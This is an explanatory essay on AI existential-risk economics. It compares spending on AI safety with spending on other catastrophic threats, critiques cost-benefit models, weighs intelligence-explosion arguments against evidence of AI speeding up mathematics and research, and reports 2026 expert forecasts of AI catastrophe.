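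Present harms also matter when they have no connection to extinction. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all of them have existential implications. If a company takes an artist's work without payment, the artist has a complaint whether or not the taking contributes to a collapse in 2040, and would have reason to resent a policy that ranked harms by how much they contributed to one.

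## 2023 to 2025: how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk

Charitable funders often compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it, which matters because the first people to work on a problem can pick the most useful jobs. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

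(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The brackets stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness.

Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 10% for misaligned AI and about 3% for engineered pandemics, so eliminating the AI risk would do about 3.3 times as much good as eliminating the pandemic risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts yearly spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million, and American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019. An extra $1 million would increase spending on AI risk by 1%, but spending on biosecurity by only 0.03%. If a 1% increase solves the same share of either problem, the extra $1 million does about 100 times as much good when spent on AI.

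That lead has since shrunk. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the grant-maker committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Replacing $100 million with $1 billion cuts AI's lead from 100-fold to tenfold.

AI's lead also depends on which biosecurity money counts. Shulman and Thornley think much of the $3 billion is ill-suited to the most extreme threats. If only Coefficient Giving's own biosecurity grants counted, about $150 million so far in 2026, an extra dollar would do twice as much good against pandemics as against AI. This uses the same estimates of the dangers as the calculation that favoured AI by 100 to one.

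### What each threat receives

| Threat | Yearly spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $2.1 trillion (2025, estimated) | Public and private investment worldwide |
| Pandemics | $3 billion (2019) | American biosecurity |
| AI | Over $1 billion (2026, expected) | AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving alone |
| Nuclear war | $47 million (average for 2014 to 2020) | Charitable grants |

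The climate figure, from Climate Policy Initiative, is about 2,000 times the AI figure, but most of that money goes to investments that can earn a return, such as solar farms that sell electricity, whereas grants for AI safety research earn nothing. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (2026) attributes 60% of the money for cutting emissions to private investors and households spending in their own countries. It also estimates that at least $6.2 trillion is needed, so the large total doesn't mean that climate funding is sufficient.

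Charities now seem to neglect nuclear risk more than AI risk. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026), a new group of funders received nearly 500 applications for work on nuclear dangers and funded 12, for a total of $5.4 million. Governments spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026), which is about 22,000 times the total of those grants.

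AI safety's share of charitable money has grown quickly. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) says that Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety. In 2026, AI safety alone should receive as much as all the causes together did in 2025.

### A careers charity turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still covering many others. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would now concentrate on AI. It thought that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive within a decade, that people could still influence it before laws and norms were set, and that too few were trying. Articles on other causes would stay online, but the charity expected to publish new ones only if they helped the arrival of AI go well. It admitted that it was "taking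 a bet" and that other causes would become more neglected as a result.

80,000 Hours' original announcement called such AI plausible by 2030. In early 2026 the charity changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thinks 2030 to 2035 is more likely than any earlier date.

Some objectors were themselves worried about AI. One critic who replied to the 80,000 Hours announcement worked on AI full-time, but argued that AI is the top priority only for people who give great weight to future generations. For everyone else, the critic thought, campaigns against factory farming would do much more good per dollar than work on AI, and the best global health charities probably would too.

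Another commenter answered that achieving a pause in AI development might cost a few billion dollars a year, or around $1 for each extra year of healthy life. This figure comes from dividing the cost by the world's population, so it assumes that the spending would certainly achieve a pause and that everyone would otherwise die. If the chance of both were 1%, the cost would be $100 per year of life, which is not clearly better value than the best health charities.

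Others worried about the gap that 80,000 Hours would leave. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to the charity for career advice. Another critic pointed out that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now. Staff replied that such work still mattered, that they didn't think everyone should work on AI, and that they were only deciding where their own efforts would do the most good next. That is a reasonable answer for one charity, but new organisations can't quickly replace an adviser that has spent 13 years building its reputation.

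### Counting only the living

Shulman, who also worked on the study of lock-in, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley first argued in 2023 that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the tenth of humanity used in the forecasting studies.

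They combine Ord's 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17%, which is about 1.85% a decade. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, an American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI part of this estimate is probably too high, because Ord's 10% includes futures in which people survive but lose control for good. The cost-benefit calculation uses only the amount by which a programme would lower the risk, not the 17%.

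Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme costing up to $400 billion and work out its value to the United States as follows:

1. They assume that the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American's risk of death then falls by five-ninths of that, which saves about 181,500 of the country's 330 million people on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
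4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With a higher value for each life and a lower discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

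The estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like this one and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Counting only the benefits to living Americans, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.077 percentage points, or about 4% of the total risk they estimate. That seems a small reduction to require, but nobody has measured whether the programme would achieve it.

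The programme is also mostly about pandemics. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of spending, of which about $300 billion would go on vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new germs and similar measures. AI safety would get at most $10 billion.

The pandemic part also has better evidence. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. There is no comparable record for AI. The chapter is therefore a strong argument for spending more to prevent catastrophes, but it doesn't show that AI should get most of the money.

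### Faster growth against extinction

A government might also ask whether the benefits of AI are worth the danger. Charles Jones, the economist whose work on research and growth Davidson had used, studied this question with a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as

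1% × v < 10%, which means v < 10.

In the United States, economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. At that level, people should start using the AI. As they get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and need extra money less, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, v reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years. By then, the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If each doubling instead adds half as much well-being as the one before, v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is just 57% higher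 and the accumulated risk is 4%.

Jones called his yearly risks "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. If the risk is 2% a year, using the AI is worthwhile only if v is below 5. It is already above that, so people should not use the AI at all, even under logarithmic utility.

If each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the last, well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, a life with infinite consumption would be 7. Someone choosing between today's life and a gamble on infinite consumption should accept at most a one in seven (14%) chance of death. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7%.

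The table uses a fuller version of the model to give the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting if the alternative is never to use the AI. In the columns for longer lives, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Well-being from each doubling | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
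|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Longer lives matter far more than greater wealth in the lower rows, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. Bostrom's later calculation accepts very high risks for the same reason. If every doubling of consumption added as much well-being as the last, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that many economists assume extra consumption loses value faster than that.

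These limits are probably too generous as a guide to policy. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many people think extinction is much worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### A share of national income

In his next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that somebody will build advanced AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person (1% × $10 million), which is more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that sum is between 5% and 6% of income a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

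The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. To find out how much to spend when money removes only part of it, Jones made four main assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, at the end of a ten-year period.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

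Optimal spending in his model is then 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the share falls to 5.9%. With modest concern for future generations, it rises to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values. The optimal share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it. In Gilson (2026), an article from his university, he says that 1% of American output is over $310 billion a year and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

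The large shares of income don't fit the simple calculation that introduces them. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life, so the plan costs about four times its benefit. The model's error seems to be that it measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats the ten-year spending period as a single year.

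Without that mismatch, Jones's main assumptions don't justify any spending. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, a benefit worth $25,000 for every $85,000 spent. Even the first dollars spent would return only about 40 cents each. His headline figures are therefore poor evidence for spending 8% or 16% of national income.

The $100,000 figure holds despite this problem, and it can still justify a large increase in spending if spending works better than Jones assumed. Spending 1% of income for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it removes about a twelfth of a 1% risk. A further $1 billion, which would double Coefficient Giving's budget for AI safety, needs to lower each American's chance of death by only one in 3.3 million to be worthwhile. Early spending could easily reduce risk more per dollar than a programme that used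 a sixth of the economy.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at the very low risk suggested by LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid an AI catastrophe. But in their comparison, this spending eliminates the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

### Guesses, waste and better uses

Critics object that this reasoning makes any gamble look good if the prize is large enough. If ten million billion future people count in full, a one in a trillion chance of saving them counts as much as saving 10,000 lives, so the argument favors whoever assumes the largest future population. Shulman and Thornley agree that the longtermist case "overshoots", and think voters would reject the sacrifices it would require. Thorstad's model also weakens the case by showing how much it depends on later centuries being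 safe.

If only living people count, the value of preventing a catastrophe is limited, and tiny reductions in its probability justify only small sums. At $7 million per life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion, so lowering their risk of death by one in a billion is worth $2.3 million.

That doesn't help if the probabilities are invented. If Shulman and Thornley's programme lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would return $65 billion for its $400 billion, and no experiment could show which figure is right. They reply that the estimates only have to exceed some low value, and Jones told Gilson that even a 1% risk would justify large sums. A government that spends nothing is also guessing, either that the danger is negligible or that nothing would help. Although the uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a precise budget, it only weakly supports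 keeping the budget close to zero.

The objection that nobody knows which spending helps is harder to answer. A government can count the protective masks it buys, but researchers still disagree about what would make a very capable AI safe. Coefficient Giving is also moving fast. It approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. It says it still turns down many good proposals. Some of these grants will probably fail. A few failures would be acceptable if funders could recognise them, but with AI safety they may not be able to.

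Spending can also pass a cost-benefit test even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate amounts to saving five million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 a life. Their preferred estimate works out at $16,000 a life. The charities that GiveWell recommends can save a life for several thousand dollars. If only present people count, the critic of 80,000 Hours therefore has a point, at least about the programme as a whole, though its best items may do far better than the average.

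The comparison matters less to a finance ministry, which rarely chooses between AI safety and malaria nets. Shulman and Thornley compare their programme with other things the American government does to save American lives, such as regulating transport and pollution, and it costs less per life than many of those. Private donors do face the choice, though they can increase funding for both causes at once. Coefficient Giving is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare this year, and GiveWell's recommendations should account for a little over a tenth of its total giving.

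Skilled people are harder to divide between causes than money. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to run them. A donor with a growing fortune can give more to both AI safety and nuclear security, but a physicist who leaves arms control to work on AI can't do both jobs.

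## 2025 to 2026: whether AI is already speeding up change

How urgent AI safety work is depends partly on how fast AI will change the world. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that once AI can do nearly all the thinking that human researchers do, it will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They thought AI was likely to reach that point within two decades.

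To convey the pace of change AI could bring, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. People land on the moon in 1929, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If technology sped up this much but people thought no faster, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

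### The arithmetic of research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much. When they wrote, this effort was rising because the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed for work of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year. For example, matching the first version of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in late 2022 and about $0.04 less than three years later. With both trends combined, companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

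Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with AI research effort growing by 2,400% a year, or 25-fold, which is 600 times as fast. This doesn't mean that AI does 600 times as much research, because the comparison is only between growth rates. But at that rate, an AI workforce that contributed a thousandth as much as people do would catch up in a little over two years.

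Making a century of progress in a decade takes much more than ten times the effort, because discoveries get harder to make. If human research effort keeps growing at 4% a year, the next hundred years will contain about as much research as 1,260 years at today's level. To fit that into ten years, effort would have to nearly double every year and end up several hundred times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the minimum increase at 600-fold. The table compares this with their projections for the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

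| | Yearly growth in research effort | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | about 2-fold | 600-fold |
| Needed if experiments slow research down | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Cautious projection | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive projection | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Only the aggressive projection relies on AI that improves its own software in an accelerating loop. The cautious projection assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity, and that other improvements have slowed too. It still yields more than 300 years of progress in the simple model behind these figures. If researchers duplicated so much work that doubling their number raised their combined output by only 41%, the model would still give about 220 years.

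MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the biggest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running short of power, probably within a decade, and that chips or data might also run out. They also accepted that more thinking alone can't speed up a drug trial or a particle accelerator, so they raised the required growth from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

That allowance is the weakest step in the argument. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, research can go at most ten times faster, which is the rate needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. If a fifth can't be sped up, the limit is five times, even with ten million AI researchers for each human one.

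MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually run laboratories with robots. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. Averaging this way can keep the overall figure high, but it makes the figure less meaningful. A decade that brought several centuries of progress in mathematics and no new medicines would be very strange, but it wouldn't resemble the twentieth century speeded up.

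They expect an industrial boom to follow, in which robots build factories that make more robots. The boom would start slowly, because today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Heat would eventually limit it on Earth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the planet receives from the sun, they would warm it by tens of degrees.

### When improvement feeds on itself

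The aggressive projection depends on the loop that Good described in 1965. Suppose AI does all the work of improving AI software, on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Let *r* be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

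If *r* = 2 and the first doubling of past research takes 12 months, the software becomes four times as efficient, so research goes four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research but takes only six months. If *r* = 0.5, the same first doubling makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes 17 months.

| Doubling of past research | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1.07 | *r* = 2 |
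|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 | 11.4 | 6 |
| Third | 24 | 10.9 | 3 |
| Fourth | 34 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 48 | 9.9 | 0.8 |

The formula reaches infinity after two years in the last column and after 21 years in the middle column, where progress over the first five doublings is hard to tell apart from steady growth. An "intelligence explosion" in the technical sense can therefore start quite slowly.

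MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate. Tadepalli (2026) later estimated the 1.07 figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In recent years the efficiency of AI software has doubled about 1.33 times a year, and dividing this by the rate for research staff at leading laboratories, which has doubled about 1.24 times a year, gives 1.07. The 95% range, 0.45 to 2.52, covers everything from a loop that fades to one faster than in the last column.

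The calculation so far treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can't do some tasks until it becomes more capable. An explosion therefore requires AI to take on new tasks and become more efficient, both fast enough. If AI only gets more efficient, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the overall pace, and if it only takes on more tasks, the same computers have to cover more work.

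To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's test tasks vary in length, each doubling should let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this growth that came from bigger computers, Tadepalli estimates the return, which must also exceed 1, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

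Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges. The result depends mostly on how fast software is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the computers needed for experiments, so a shortage of them could stop an explosion even if both conditions hold.

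### Whether the loop sustains itself now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI can speed up AI research enough to sustain its own improvement. It measures AI's ability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests. On its figures, making AI software three times as efficient raises the index by about seven points. Research effort has recently had to triple for efficiency to triple. Self-improvement can therefore sustain itself only if a seven-point rise is enough to triple research effort, which works out at about 15% a point.

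The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, so the true figure is probably lower. But they think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

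Their conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the engineers' 9% would exceed it. If AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, below even the lower threshold. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to choose between these cases. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research.

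### Fast growth without infinity

Toby Ord, who had debated the hinge of history with MacAskill, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. This is easy to miss in the usual equations because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

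If every generation takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years, so the total improvement over that time is finite, however large each generation's improvement is. The formula can reach infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. For example, if the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years. Ord doubts that this can continue for long, because training a large model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time.

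He finds it plausible that progress will start at the pace human researchers set, then accelerate as AI shortens each generation. It would settle at a steady but much higher rate when generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off as it nears some limit on ability. The acceleration would be a transition between two steady rates.

Ord also concludes that measuring the loop over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the condition for one depends on how returns behave along the whole path. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, the total would still be finite at every date. Measured returns above 1 are therefore only limited evidence for an explosion, and estimates as close to 1 as 1.07 are very little evidence either way.

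Rapid improvement could still be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

### Thorstad's doubts and slow adoption

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Because this would take a long run of accelerating growth, he thinks its defenders need strong evidence, and he finds their arguments too weak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists his paper among what may be the strongest arguments against an explosion.

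He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and his colleagues had shown. If one part of a process is hard to improve, it can hold back all the others. Chips are approaching physical limits. And huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest, steady gains in performance, such as in chess.

The 2026 models already include much of this. In them, *r* can fall below 1 because ideas get harder to find, and Tadepalli's second condition is about stubborn tasks. The chess example is weaker than it seems because it depends on the scale. Ord explains that chess programs improve at a steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponentially if measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's demand for evidence has held up best. Two years later, careful attempts to meet it have produced estimates of *r* both above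 and below 1.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, and the whole change took about 40 years.

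This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and building sites, where mistakes can be serious and rules change slowly, but much weaker for AI research. A laboratory that builds a better coding tool can use it immediately, without having to persuade customers or satisfy regulators. Slow adoption could therefore delay AI's transformation of the economy for many years without preventing the feedback loop inside the laboratories. It would also leave the rest of society less prepared, which is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern.

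### What has sped up

The clearest speed-up is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) calls the leading AI systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems. AI or people relying heavily on it have solved dozens of these problems in the last few months. In mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics was still a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

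It is harder to say how much faster mathematics is moving. In an August 2026 note on the pace of discovery, METR examined lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. From 2019 to 2025, people solved just under two problems a year from one list, by the mathematician Ben Green. Since Green last revised it in December 2025, three had been wholly or partly solved, two of them with AI. METR considered such counts weak evidence of acceleration, but the counts don't include the Riemann hypothesis, which was solved in November.

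AI's two results on Green's list were negative answers, and so was its best-known result on another list, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomials. These three results might suggest that AI is mainly good at disproving conjectures, although the Riemann hypothesis required a proof.

Smaller problems have been solved in large numbers. On a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, reports that the company retracted three and revised 14 more within a day. Together, these make up 2% of the papers, though one day is not long enough to find every mistake.

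The cost is also low. In late July, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each costing less than $2,000. Nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve at similar cost. If nine in ten attempts failed, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, still far less than a mathematician's yearly salary.

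Outside mathematics, the evidence of faster change is uneven. METR found the sharpest rise in reports of software security flaws. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, had six reported flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But discoveries can increase much faster than their effects. In a broader count, newly reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%.

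METR found no clear acceleration in algorithm optimisation, even though computers can check such work easily. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the one change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

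This is the most important negative result, because the loop depends on better algorithms. METR called it a puzzle and suggested that laboratories may be keeping their best discoveries secret, that people may have spent much more on finding security flaws, or that AI may be worse at this kind of work. If laboratories are keeping discoveries secret, the public record is weak evidence about the loop. If AI is worse at this work, its surprising success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon it will speed up its own development.

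Evidence from inside the laboratories points to a real gain of uncertain size. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures:

- Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
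- In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones. People are also bad at judging their own productivity. A controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has published an equally careful measurement for late 2026. The increase in OpenAI's computing use may be better evidence, because computing power is scarce and researchers could have used it for something else.

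Forecasts of a further speed-up vary widely. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, superforecasters gave a median chance of 8%, and experts 20%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective computing power counts better software as well as more chips. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These are different events, since a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

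### What has not

A general speed-up should appear in output, productivity or jobs, but so far it is hard to find. World output is still growing at about 3% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% in total over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

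Output figures may miss part of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues also cite experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain far more from chatbots than AI companies earn from them. Output mostly counts what people pay for a service, so it leaves out much of that gain.

A shortage of computing power could also slow AI progress. Electricity or capital may run short, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A moderate slowdown would have little effect on MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious projection, which requires computing power for AI only to double each year. But if hardware growth slows, more of any future acceleration will have to come from software, where the evidence is weakest.

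### How both can be true

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two records. They distinguish narrow abilities, such as proving theorems and writing code that a computer can check, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. A system can practise millions of times on problems with checkable answers, but it can't learn as quickly whether a negotiation went well or a patient was better off five years later. Narrow abilities could therefore improve rapidly while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace.

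If AI makes some kinds of work ten times as productive, and those kinds account for 2% of the economy's costs, the same output needs 1.8% less labour and equipment. The economy can then grow by a little under 2% in total, which would be difficult to notice among the normal ups and downs if it were spread over two or three years. Mathematics is a far smaller part of the economy than 2%, and a new theorem may take decades to affect what anyone buys.

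The lack of much change in the economic figures is therefore weak evidence against a century of progress in a decade, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expected that pace only after AI had matched human researchers in nearly all their thinking. The mathematical results are not strong evidence for it either, because mathematics needs no laboratories, trials or factories, and they named it among the fields that would speed up most. The new proofs are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will take decades.

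Fields that mix thought with slow physical work would provide a better test. If AI began to shorten the time it takes to develop a drug, a battery or a new kind of chip, the bottlenecks would be less severe than the sceptics believe. If those times barely changed while hundreds more theorems were proved, the tenth or fifth of research that can't be sped up would be limiting overall progress.

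## 2026: where AI stands among global threats

In 2026, several groups ranked AI against other threats or ranked the dangers within AI. One group looked at the chance of an enormous disaster and found that AI could account for two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century. Another looked at how many years of healthy life better policy could save, and ranked AI well below obesity. Both results could be right because they measure different things.

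### AI's share of the danger

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June. For the questions about global catastrophes, it asked them to imagine two versions of 2030. In the slow version, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid version, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

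| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated each expert's estimate for AI as a share of their estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

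These answers suggest that experts saw AI as adding to the other dangers. A 2% risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of about 7%, so the risk from everything else is around 5% in both versions. This is a rough check, because a median share is not the same as one median divided by another.

AI's place in the ranking therefore depends heavily on how fast it improves. If the two versions are equally likely, the estimated AI risk is 6%, slightly more than all the other risks together. Progress in mathematics and software has been very fast since the survey closed, but the rapid version also requires machines that can do a surgeon's or a plumber's work by 2030, which looks much harder.
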